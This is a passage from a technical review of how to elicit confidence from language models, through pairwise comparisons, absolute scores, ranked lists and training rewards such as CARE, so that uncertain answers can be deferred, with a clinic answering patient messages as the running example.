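If the contradictions came only from random noise, the two figures in each cell would be about equal, but in seven of the eight cells the model favored the summary next to the article. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the prompt's layout, and a test with one layout is weak evidence of the bias under another.

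*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives another way to tell position bias from noise. Suppose a model picks text A with probability *p* in either order. When the texts are swapped, it reverses its choice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. If it instead ignores the texts and picks the first position with probability *q*, it reverses with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which ranges from 50% to 100%. A Gemma model reversed 78.8% of its choices, the rate expected from a model that ignores the texts and picks the first position 88% of the time.

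Stronger models can be much more consistent when the two replies are swapped. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a range of judges on 1,850 pairs of replies and found GPT-6 Astra the most consistent. JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a choice with probabilities but no text, reversed 95 choices (5%), and had given a probability of .9 or more in only three of those. Such reversals mostly occur on pairs that the model can hardly tell apart. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47–51% of the others, which is about chance.

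The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use

*p*′(A over B) = ½ × (*p*(A over B, A first) + 1 − *p*(B over A, B first))

If the model gives A a probability of .70 when A comes first, and gives B .60 when B comes first, the average for A is ½ × (.70 + .40) = .55. If the model only picks a question, without giving a probability, and its pick changes when the order is swapped, each question gets half a win. *What Proves You Wrong* warns against counting the two replies as separate observations, because that would make the evidence look twice as large as it is.

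Averaging doubles the number of calls, and if a model nearly always follows the position, most of its averages will be close to .5 and give little information about the questions. Balancing the positions over the whole batch takes fewer calls. The procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues may already do this, since its pseudocode lists each question first in its own 15 draws and second whenever another question draws it, which happens about 15 times, give or take four. If the prompts keep that order, a constant bias toward one position mostly cancels out. *OSCAR* (2026) instead adds a position effect, *b*, to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of A beating B become θ(A) − θ(B) + *b* when A comes first. Estimating *b* takes no extra calls, as long as strong questions don't always appear in the same position.

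A few reversed choices may hardly affect the final ranking. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats political science studies with models as judges. When the items in each pair swapped order, JEV reversed 8.8% of its choices in one study and 8.5% in another. The scores from the two orders still had a correlation of .982, because each score draws on many comparisons.

The same study shows why repeating an identical question is a poor use of a call. JEV repeated its choice in 98.6% of 493 replays, so replays alone would have missed most of its inconsistency. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, similarly found that fewer than 7.75% of labels changed over three runs. Swapping the order or using a new opponent is more useful.

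### Cycles

A model can pick the same winner in every pair when the options are swapped and still choose in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the triples whose three winners all stayed the same after the swap, but only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples met that condition, depending on the model and layout. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models compared long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

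Qian and colleagues report a much higher rate, .44, for eight small open models that judged which chat replies were more engaging. This can't be a plain count of cycles, because each conversation had six candidate replies, which form 20 triples, and at most eight of these (40%) can be circular. Position bias probably explains the higher figure. Before the two presentation orders are averaged, a model can prefer A to B in one order and B to A in the other, and the formula can then count cycles in both directions.

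Fewer cycles don't always mean better judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found more cycles when models reasoned before choosing, even though reasoning made their choices more accurate. Cycles are also more common among items of similar quality, according to work reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), and misordering two nearly equal answers does little harm.

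Aggregation gives each question a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the three questions have no other matches, Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores, which is sensible. Elo scores depend on the order of the matches. With the settings above and the matches in the order listed, Elo gives 821 for A, 1104 for B and 1075 for C. Only matches against other questions provide real evidence for separating the three.

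### Ties and forced choices between equals

In many pairs in a batch, the two items are about equally safe, so it seems natural to let the model output a tie. Bradley-Terry can handle ties easily. For instance, Ocampo and colleagues enter each tie as two matches, with one win for each side. Shrivastava and colleagues leave ties to future work.

However, letting the model declare a tie can make its choices less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added this option, the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order rose in six of eight settings. For GPT-5 mini with the article above, that share rose from 27% to 39%. Outright reversals fell to 13%, but in another 26% of pairs the model declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek declared a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70%.

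Allowing ties worked better when the models judged four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing. Disagreement fell by 44–65% compared with judging the same criteria without ties or analysis. But the same summary then won in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. A clinic using this method to rank its messages would therefore pay for many model calls that add little information about their order.

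Forcing the model to choose between two questions it is equally confident about is acceptable if it chooses at random, because those choices average out when each question is compared with many others. If the model breaks ties systematically, such as by question length or topic familiarity, the ranking will be biased.

### The size of a preference

A plain choice also hides how strong the preference is. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of .55 against B and .95 against C. Both count as one win for A. The version of Bradley-Terry that Qian and colleagues call "soft" keeps the difference. Where the ordinary version would multiply the likelihood by Pr(A beats B), the soft one multiplies it by

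Pr(A beats B)^*p* × (1 − Pr(A beats B))^(1 − *p*)

with *p* as the model's stated or measured preference for A. Taken alone, and without a penalty, each comparison fits best when the predicted chance equals *p*. The distance in θ is then .2 between A and B and 2.9 between A and C.

This extra detail helps only if the probabilities are consistent with one another. Qian and colleagues ranked summaries and found that, for six of eight models used alone, rankings from plain choices agreed more closely with human ratings than rankings from probabilities did. When they pooled all eight models, probabilities did better, with a rank correlation of .49 against .47, apparently because the models' inconsistencies partly canceled out. A clinic that uses one model therefore has no strong reason to prefer probabilities. It would also have to compute them from the model's token probabilities or ask the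 model to state them, and stated numbers may cluster here as they do in absolute elicitation.

### The number of comparisons

Shrivastava and colleagues ranked 250 questions at a time. There are 250! possible orders and each comparison has two outcomes, so even a perfectly consistent model needs more than log₂ 250! ≈ 1,636 comparisons to sort the questions, or about 6.5 per question. Getting near that minimum requires choosing each pair based on earlier results. The procedure instead chooses pairs at random and makes up to 3,750 comparisons, which cover at most 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs. It therefore misses most pairs of neighbors in the true order, and only a direct comparison can settle which of two neighbors comes first.

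Noise raises the number further. If a model picks the right one of two answers 76% of the time, as in the earlier example of the booster and the rash, each choice gives only about 0.2 bits of information about the order. Fifteen choices per question give at most 3 bits, less than half of what a full sort requires.

Deferral doesn't need a full sort, though, because the order within the deferred and released groups doesn't matter. Splitting 250 answers into 75 to defer and 175 to release takes only about 216 bits of information, or less than one bit per question. A few noisy comparisons per question can therefore be useful for deferral even though they leave much of the ranking unsettled.

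It is less obvious that comparisons should beat a stated score. A comparison conveys at most 1 bit, while the scores that Dai and Wang collected had a reported entropy of .95 to 1.88 bits. Both figures are only upper limits on how much information a judgment carries about correctness. If comparisons rank answers better, either each judgment is more informative about which answers are right, or the advantage comes from making 15 calls instead of one. Shrivastava and colleagues control for the number of calls by giving self-consistency the same number.

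Two methods that make the same number of calls can differ in cost. A comparison has a long prompt, containing two questions and two answers, but its reply is one sentence. Each additional sample for self-consistency has a short prompt but requires a full new answer, perhaps with pages of reasoning. Yao and colleagues cite prices for GPT-OSS 120B at which an output token costs 4.6 times as much as an input token. When answers are long, 15 comparisons could therefore cost less than 15 samples.

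Comparisons can also cause delays, because a clinic has to wait for a batch of messages to compare unless it keeps a fixed set of reference questions.

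## Experiments comparing pairwise and absolute confidence

The main evidence that comparing confidence works better than scoring it comes from one experiment on models that are now old. In February 2025, Shrivastava and colleagues tested pairwise elicitation on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 14 sets of multiple-choice questions and report taking 250 questions from each. Eight sets were MMLU subjects, and the others included graduate-level science (GPQA), medical examinations (MedQA) and everyday social situations (SIQA).

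The experiments compared pairwise confidence with two absolute methods. In the direct method, the model saw two made-up examples, then gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 1 in one reply. In self-consistency, the model did this 15 times with some randomness, and a program combined the results into one answer and one score. The pairwise method used 15 calls per question for comparisons, plus the call that produced the answer.

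### Gains in selective accuracy

The table shows selective accuracy AUC, averaged over the 14 sets. The pairwise column uses TrueSkill to turn the comparisons into scores.

| Model | Direct score | Self-consistency | Pairwise (TrueSkill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | .762 | .774 | .823 |
| GPT-4 | .782 | .813 | .823 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .787 | .811 | .818 |
| GPT-4o | .840 | .854 | .871 |
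| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .853 | .865 | .864 |

Pairwise confidence gains an average of 3.5 points over direct scores and 1.7 over self-consistency. The first gain means that, averaged over all coverages, about 3.5 fewer of every 100 released answers are wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues calculated these gains with the best of three aggregation methods for each model. This could have inflated the gains, but they are nearly the same with TrueSkill for every model, at 3.5 and 1.6 points.

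Llama raises the averages considerably. It gained 6.1 points over direct scores and 4.9 over self-consistency, while Claude gained 1.1 points over direct scores and lost 0.1 against self-consistency. Without Llama, the average gains fall to 2.9 points over direct scores and 0.9 over self-consistency.

The type of question also matters. These are averages over the five models:

| Type of question | Direct score | Self-consistency | Pairwise (TrueSkill) |
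|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics, medicine and computing (7 sets) | .759 | .772 | .803 |
| Law, ethics, economics and policy (4 sets) | .842 | .861 | .877 |
| Common sense and common misconceptions (3 sets) | .861 | .894 | .875 |

In all five models, comparisons beat self-consistency on college chemistry and conceptual physics but lost to it on CommonsenseQA. One untested explanation is that science questions differ visibly in difficulty, so a model shown two of them can identify the harder one.

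TrueSkill beat the direct score in 61 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. It beat self-consistency in only 41, lost in 27 and tied in two. If the combinations were independent and each method were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 27 would occur about one time in nine.

### Discrimination without the effect of accuracy

By AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on how many questions a model gets right, the advantage over self-consistency nearly disappears:

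| Model | Direct score | Self-consistency | Elo | TrueSkill | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | .575 | .774 | .849 | .856 | .852 |
| GPT-4 | .642 | .730 | .708 | .719 | .713 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .627 | .700 | .689 | .713 | .712 |
| GPT-4o | .698 | .774 | .762 | .763 | .758 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .685 | .726 | .711 | .713 | .713 |
| Average | .645 | .741 | .744 | .753 | .749 |
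| Average without Llama | .663 | .733 | .718 | .727 | .724 |

For GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude, self-consistency has a higher AUROC than any of the pairwise scores. TrueSkill has the highest average AUROC only because of Llama. All three kinds of pairwise score are clearly better than direct scores, with or without Llama.

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, comparisons have better selective accuracy than self-consistency but a worse AUROC. The direct scores help explain this because they apply to the same answers as the comparisons, so any gap between those two methods comes only from how they rank the answers. Compared with direct scores, TrueSkill raised GPT-4o's AUROC by .065 and its selective accuracy by 3.1 points. Self-consistency raised AUROC by more, .076, but selective accuracy by only 1.4 points. In all five models, self-consistency gained less selective accuracy per point of AUROC than the comparisons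 did.

There are two likely reasons. Self-consistency can change the answer, and the combined answers may have been less accurate than the original ones. Self-consistency also gives its highest scores to mistakes the model repeats in every sample, and errors at the top of the ranking reduce selective accuracy most. Shrivastava and colleagues do not report the accuracy of each set of answers, so the two effects cannot be separated.

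### Sampling error

Shrivastava and colleagues give no error bars, but it is possible to estimate them. Hanley and McNeil published the usual approximation for AUROC in 1982. For *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and an AUROC of *A*,

variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*R* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*W* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*RW*)

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With 200 right answers, 50 wrong ones and an AUROC of .75, the standard error is .034. The 95% margin for one question set is therefore about .07 in either direction, so results for single sets mean little.

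The actual standard error is probably larger for some sets, because most of the eight MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions in their published test sets, not the stated 250. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the standard error rises to .054.

Averaging over 14 sets reduces the error to about .01. The difference between two methods has a similar error if their results on each set have a correlation of about .5. The gaps of .011 to .013 between TrueSkill and self-consistency for GPT-4, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude could therefore easily be due to chance. Llama's gap of .082 and most of the gains over direct scores are unlikely to be due to chance, though Claude's gain of .028 is only two or three standard errors.

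### A second look at the answer

The pairwise procedure ranked answers better than direct scores did, but comparing was not the only difference between the two methods. The model gave its direct score in the same reply as its answer. For the comparisons, it saw each finished answer again in new prompts, about 30 times on average. A fair control would show the model one finished answer at a time, ask for a score 15 times and average the scores. Shrivastava and colleagues did not include this control.

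When GPT-4o compared questions without seeing its answers, its selective accuracy AUC fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% it got by directly scoring each answer once. This drop doesn't exactly measure the value of seeing the answers again, because the prompt's wording also changed. The new prompt asked which question was more difficult, without specifying for whom.

It is unclear whether a second look at the answer helps. Meyer and colleagues found no consistent benefit in a small test that asked for confidence in a second call. The answer's role in the conversation may also matter, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it affects the level of stated confidence. A direct score follows an answer in the model's own turn, while the pairwise prompt gives the model both answers to judge.

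This uncertainty is greatest for Llama. Its direct scores had the lowest AUROC of the five models and its comparisons had the highest, a gap of .281. If some of its answers had obvious defects, scoring each finished answer once might have revealed them just as well as comparisons.

### Ties, extra calls and tuning

Direct scores also produce many ties. Shrivastava and colleagues cite their earlier finding that GPT-4 gave the same score, .9, to half of its answers across 12 question sets. That score alone accounts for ties in at least a quarter of all pairs of answers.

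Ties could account for most of GPT-4's gap between direct scores (.642) and TrueSkill (.719). Suppose the direct scores tie a third of the right-wrong pairs. AUROC gives each tie half credit, so those pairs contribute 1/3 × ½ = .167, and the scores must order 71% of the remaining pairs correctly to reach .642. That is close to TrueSkill's 72% over all pairs. The comparison is slightly unfair to TrueSkill, because the pairs that direct scores can separate are probably easier, and TrueSkill might do better than 72% on them. The published results do not include the share of ties, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

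More calls helped, up to a point. Shrivastava and colleagues compared the pairwise method with self-consistency at three budgets:

| Calls per question | Gain for GPT-4o | Gain for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 15 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

For GPT-4o, ten comparisons per question did as well against self-consistency as 15 did. Selective accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.8% when the model was asked to reason before each choice, a drop too small to show that reasoning does harm in general. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the model, when reasoning, sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

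The pairwise method also used some labeled data. For question sets with enough spare examples, the researchers used 100 of them to tune settings such as the number of Elo passes or the initial uncertainty in TrueSkill for the best selective accuracy AUC. This tuning probably made little difference, because even switching between aggregation methods changed the average AUC by less than half a point. The absolute methods also had an advantage, since the researchers used the best direct prompt and the best self-consistency method from earlier studies.

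### Newer models

No replication of the experiment on models from 2026 appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), applied pairwise elicitation to six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Phi-3, on questions about 37 programming languages. The paper compares average confidence with average accuracy but does not test whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result.

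It also treats rescaled Elo and TrueSkill scores as a model's estimate of its own accuracy, and finds that the stronger models may be underconfident. But in Elo, the winner of each comparison gains exactly what the loser loses, so the average score before rescaling is always the starting score. After the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average falls somewhere in the middle, whether the model is weak or strong. A strong model will therefore look underconfident even if it would state the right probability for every answer.

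In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) have the model pick which of two questions it is surer of before it answers both, so it cannot review its answers when choosing. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, mainly to study the effects of training.

Newer models may also give better direct scores, which would leave less for comparisons to improve. The direct scores in the 2025 experiment averaged an AUROC of .645. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), whose tests include agentic tasks, reports AUROCs between .58 and .94 for stated confidence, averaging about .80 over 12 results. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a clinic shouldn't assume that a current model's scores are as poor as GPT-4's were.

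It is less clear that models with good direct scores gain less from comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute Claude's small gain to its good absolute judgments, but GPT-4o gained more than twice as much even though its direct scores had a slightly higher AUROC (.698 against Claude's .685).

### Difficulty for human test takers

Several studies have compared pairwise and absolute formats for judgments other than confidence, such as how hard a question is for people. Difficulty for people resembles confidence, but a model can easily answer some questions that most people get wrong, so these experiments test the format and not how well a model predicts its own errors.

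*Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (Raina and Gales, 2024) tested both formats on 658 questions from Cambridge English tests, which had difficulty scores based on test takers' results. In the absolute format, ChatGPT 3.5 rated each question from 1 to 10, and the question's score was the average of 250 ratings. In the pairwise format, the model compared each question with 250 others, and the question's score was the number of times the model called it harder. The rank correlation with the test-based difficulty scores was .183 for the ratings and .404 for the comparisons.

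This is good evidence for pairwise comparison, because both formats used 250 calls per question and averaging so many ratings should leave few ties. The comparisons did slightly better than a classifier trained on about 100,000 questions labeled by level, which reached .387. But the model was already old in 2024, and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, reached only .175 with 100 comparisons per question.

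Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, ran a similar test in October 2026 with six open-weight models. The questions came from licensing examinations for American doctors (USMLE) and physician assistants (PANCE). Each model rated every question once, as a percentile of difficulty, and compared it with about 40 others, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows rank correlations with the true difficulty:

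| Model | USMLE: comparisons / rating | PANCE: comparisons / rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | .424 / .349 | .439 / .411 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | .396 / .263 | .348 / .249 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .342 / .288 | .318 / .226 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | .294 / .239 | .246 / .176 |
| MedGemma 27B | .232 / .134 | .158 / .131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .174 / .077 | .062 / .154 |

Pairwise comparisons did better than a single rating in 11 of the 12 cases, but they used about 40 calls per question instead of one. The extra calls don't seem to fully explain the difference, because the pairwise order still did better in nine cases with only five comparisons per question. The researchers did not test an average of five ratings, which would have been a fairer baseline.

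The prompts also differed in role as well as format. The model had to act as an experienced question writer and expert in testing when rating, and as a candidate taking the examination when comparing. Either role could be better for judging difficulty, whether the model rates or compares.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that ratings do worse partly because the model doesn't know how able the candidates are, so it can't adjust its scale to their ability. This can't explain much of the gap in the table, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings. Ties and inconsistent ratings are more likely causes.

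More comparisons did not help Gemma 3, which judged the questions poorly. Its correlation on the PANCE questions was .056 with five comparisons per question and .062 with 40, although it chose the same question in both orders 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did well with a single rating and no comparisons, reaching a correlation of .443 on the USMLE test questions and .488 on the PANCE ones. The best systems that combined signals from the open-weight models reached .447 and .494, differences within the sampling error. Xiong and colleagues did not have Claude make comparisons, so their results don't show whether comparisons would have helped it.

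### Probability-weighted scores for texts

Political scientists often need to place texts on a scale, such as how negative a campaign advertisement is. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested ways of doing this with five open-weight models. The models judged survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding.

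Comparisons beat plain scores from 1 to 9, because the models used only a few of the nine numbers. The researchers also tried a third method, which averaged the nine numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model gives a probability of .6 to "8" and .4 to "7", the plain score is 8 and the weighted score is 7.6. A text with probabilities of .9 and .1 would also get a plain 8, but its weighted score would be 7.9, so the weighting distinguishes the two texts without another call to the model.

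The table shows rank correlations with human judgments for four of the models, after each had seen five examples:

| Model | Fear: comparisons / weighted score | Negativity: comparisons / weighted score | Grandstanding: comparisons / weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .81 / .81 | .84 / .87 | .40 / .57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | .85 / .85 | .85 / .90 | .59 / .61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .84 / .87 | .87 / .92 | .56 / .66 |
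| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 / .78 | .74 / .90 | .36 / .61 |

The weighted scores did at least as well as comparisons every time, even though each text appeared in 20 to 38 comparisons on average. The test slightly favored comparisons, because the reference scores came from people's pairwise choices. The one advantage of comparisons was that, for Qwen 2.5 72B, they produced scores numerically closer to the reference scores on fear and grandstanding, though they ranked the texts less well.

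The result suggests that much of the benefit of comparing comes from finer distinctions, which token probabilities can provide with far less computation. It would be easy to test this for confidence by weighting stated scores by their token probabilities and comparing the results with pairwise elicitation. Shrivastava and colleagues used only methods that work without token probabilities, because providers of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not release these probabilities.

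### Comparisons by a smaller model

Pairwise comparison did clearly worse than absolute scoring in one recent test. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had models propose matches between records, then ranked the matches by how likely they were to be correct. This is closer to judging confidence than ranking by difficulty or negativity is, because the question is whether a model's own output is right. The researchers either used confidence scores that GPT-5.2 gave each match after careful reasoning or sorted the matches in 15 rounds of pairwise comparisons.

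The experiments measured recall (the share of all true matches that each method found) at a fixed precision (the share of accepted matches that were correct). A precision of 90% corresponds to a selective risk of 10%.

| Precision | Recall with confidence scores | Recall with pairwise sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Sorting found less than half as many matches as the single score at 90% precision, and less than a quarter as many at 99%. However, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, made the comparisons, so the test doesn't show that comparing is worse when the same model does both. The researchers used the cheaper model because sorting takes many calls. A clinic with a fixed budget would face the same choice between one score from a strong model and many comparisons by a weaker one. In the test on medical questions, Claude's single rating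 matched the weaker models' best result from combining comparisons with other signals.

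## Ranked lists and training on order

A ranked list yields many comparisons from one call. If a model orders *k* answers from most to least sure, the order implies *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 45 for ten. Shrivastava and colleagues used up to 3,750 pairwise calls to rank 250 questions. Putting each question in three lists of ten would take 75 calls, imply 3,375 comparisons, and give the model a tenth as much to read.

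The 45 comparisons implied by a ranked list of ten answers are less informative than 45 separate comparisons, though. Suppose the model forms one impression of each answer and sorts the answers by those impressions. If it misjudges its answer about the rash and ranks it first instead of last, nine of the comparisons are wrong. In separate comparisons, the model would judge that answer again each time, and random errors would partly cancel out. A ranked list of ten therefore carries about as much information as ten scores without ties.

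The method that combines the lists should allow for this. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a list as a series of choices, in which the model picks the surest answer, then the surest of the rest, and so on. If the answers have strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, then

Pr(1, then 2, then 3) = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) × *s*₂ / (*s*₂ + *s*₃)

If three items have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them from strongest to weakest is 4/7 × 2/3, or .38. A ranked list of ten items counts as nine choices. Treating it as 45 independent matches in a Bradley-Terry model would make the scores look more certain than they are.

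### Position and length

A researcher can test for position bias between two answers by asking in both orders. With ten answers, rotating the list so that each one appears in every position takes ten calls, which uses up much of the saving. Shuffling the lists is a remedy that takes fewer calls. Each answer has to appear in several lists anyway, so a program can put it near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

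Long prompts can also lead to mistakes. Ten patient messages with ten replies can run to several pages, and the model may leave an answer out of its ranking, include one twice or mix up two patients. A program can catch the first two mistakes by checking that every answer appears exactly once, but this check can't detect that the model mixed up two patients.

The best-known tests of ranked lists concern relevance. In 2023, for instance, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 reorder passages by relevance to a search query, in overlapping windows of 20. Good results in search don't show that a model can rank ten of its own answers by how likely they are to be right, because a model can judge relevance by reading the passage but can't check its own answers in the same way.

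### Best-worst choices and batch scores

In a best-worst choice, the model names only the answer it is surest of and the one it is least sure of. With four answers, this orders five of the six pairs, and with *k* answers it orders 2*k* − 3. The model doesn't have to order the answers in the middle, where the differences are smallest and a forced order is most likely to be arbitrary. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found in 2017 that people's best-worst choices gave more repeatable scores than ratings did for the same number of judgments, but the people were judging how positive or negative words and phrases are, not their own confidence.

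For deferral, it may be enough to ask the model only which answers it is least sure of. A clinic that can refer a fifth of its messages could show the model ten answers and ask for the two it is least sure of. The reply orders only 16 of the 45 pairs, but those are the pairs that matter for deferral, each with one referred answer and one released answer. The drawback is that the number of referrals is the same for every list, so if one list contains five errors, at least three of them get through.

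A model can also score a batch of answers in one prompt, which lets it compare them. It still gives each answer a number, so ties are possible and the numbers keep their meaning as probabilities. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, use a similar setting called iterative tagging. A model receives a finished text and scores each sentence from 0 to 10, with the earlier sentences and their scores in view. The setting is meant for testing different models on the same text. Finding out whether seeing the other sentences helps would require also scoring each sentence alone.

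Iterative tagging also treats the sentences unequally, because the model scores the first with no other scores to compare it to and the tenth after seeing nine. An unusually high first score could raise the later ones. Showing all the answers before asking for any score would reduce this problem.

### Candidate answers to one question

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) compares possibilities within one question, as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. The questions had options that combined two answers, such as "a marker AND chalk" for what to write with on a whiteboard. The model judged each simple answer separately, and a program worked out which combined option had to be right.

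They compared several ways of getting those judgments. In the paired format, one prompt contained two opposing statements, that chalk is something you would use on a whiteboard and that it is not, and the model chose between them. In the independent format, the model judged each statement true or false in its own prompt. Both formats used token probabilities. In a third, the model stated a number from 0 to 10 for each statement, again in separate prompts. The table shows macro-F1, which here nearly equals the percentage of questions answered correctly, on the reading-comprehension questions:

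| Model | Paired | Independent | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.5 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 66.8 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 79.8 | 79.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 84.0 | 78.6 |

Pairing a statement with its denial helps the three smallest models, makes little difference to Ministral and does slightly worse than independent judgments in the largest model. A small model may call both statements true when it judges them separately, and having to choose between them prevents this. The largest model may rarely make that mistake. The experiment measures how well the judgments identify the right option, not how well they support abstention. Choosing between a statement and its denial is also closer to P(True) than to comparing two questions.

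Junias and Pacheco also used comparisons without making extra calls. They corrected each score using its size and its standing among the other scores for the same question, such as its rank and its distance from the highest. On the commonsense questions, this lowered the Brier score from .192 to .146, while an ordinary correction based on size alone lowered it to .168. Comparing scores helps here because exactly one option per question is right, so a high score for one option is evidence about the others. Patient messages aren't connected in this way, since whether the answer about the rash is right doesn't depend on how sure the model is about the booster.

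A comparison within one question can even mislead a system that has to decide which questions to hand over. Suppose the model's candidate answers have these chances of being right:

| | Best candidate | Each listed rival | None of those listed | Best preferred to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | Eczema, 30% | Ringworm and scabies, 5% each | 60% | 86% |
| Drug dose | 400 mg, 80% | 200 mg, 20% | 0% | 80% |

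The last column divides the chance of the best candidate by the combined chance of the pair, so for the rash it is .30/.35. Eczema beats its rivals more clearly than 400 mg beats 200 mg, but eczema is wrong 70% of the time. A clinic that released the answers with the clearest win first would release eczema before 400 mg, which is the wrong order. Adding "none of these" as a candidate exposes the problem, because eczema loses to it by two to one.

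### Moving the comparisons into training

Ranking a batch takes extra calls every time new messages arrive. Training can avoid this by rewarding a model for putting its scores in a good order. The trained model then states a confidence with each answer, as in ordinary absolute elicitation, without any comparisons.

The method with the strongest published results at strict risk limits is CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), from Rodriguez and Rohrbach. RLCR, the reward with a Brier penalty, looks at one answer at a time. CARE looks at a pool of answers to different questions:

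1. The model answers 12 questions 32 times each and states a confidence every time, which gives a pool of 384 answers.
2. A program sorts the pool by confidence.
3. For each of seven tolerated risks, from 0% to 25%, the program finds the threshold τ that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate within the limit.
4. Each answer gets a reward for each threshold, depending on which side of it the confidence *c* lies and how far away.

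The reward at one threshold is

(2*z* − 1) × sign(*c* − τ) × |*c* − τ|^*p*

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the main experiments use *p* = 2. With a threshold of .5, a right answer with a confidence of .7 earns .2² = .04, and one with a confidence of .3 loses .04. For wrong answers the signs are reversed.

The threshold τ depends on how much risk the system tolerates. In an invented pool of five answers, a system that tolerates 0% risk can release the top two, so τ is .8. At 25%, it can release four answers, one of them wrong, so τ is .6.

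| Answer | Confidence | Reward at 0% risk (τ = .8) | Reward at 25% risk (τ = .6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | .9 | +.01 | +.09 |
| Right | .8 | 0 | +.04 |
| Wrong | .7 | +.01 | −.01 |
| Right | .6 | −.04 | 0 |
| Wrong | .4 | +.16 | +.04 |

The wrong answer at .7 earns a reward under the strict limit, which would have withheld it, and a penalty under the lenient limit, which would have released it.

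### The need for varied scores

Rodriguez and Rohrbach object to rewards such as RLCR because they push confidence toward 1 for right answers and toward 0 for wrong ones, which would erase the differences in confidence between answers. But the model doesn't know in advance which answers are right, so RLCR rewards it most for stating the true probability that its answer is right, which in theory preserves those differences.

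In fact, CARE's coverage reward has a stronger pull toward the extremes. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is right. One answer in 384 hardly moves the threshold, so the expected reward is

(2*q* − 1) × sign(*c* − τ) × |*c* − τ|^*p*

If *q* is above .5, this keeps rising until *c* reaches 1, whatever the threshold. If *q* is below .5, it is highest at *c* = 0. A model that followed only this reward would give a confidence of 1 to every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and the clinic could no longer tell an answer with a 95% chance of being right from one with a 55% chance.

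CARE counteracts this with two further rewards for varied scores. The entropy reward divides the scale into 100 bins and favors scores in bins that few answers in the pool use. The uniqueness reward is 1 − 2*u*, where *u* is the share of the pool within .01 of the answer's score. An answer scored .90 gets a uniqueness reward of 0 if half of the pool is scored .90, and .9 if 5% of the pool is. These rewards make high scores scarce. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains more from a high score than one with a 60% chance, because the factor 2*q* − 1 is .9 for the first and .2 for the second. The model therefore gets the most reward by giving the scarce high scores to the answers most likely to be right.

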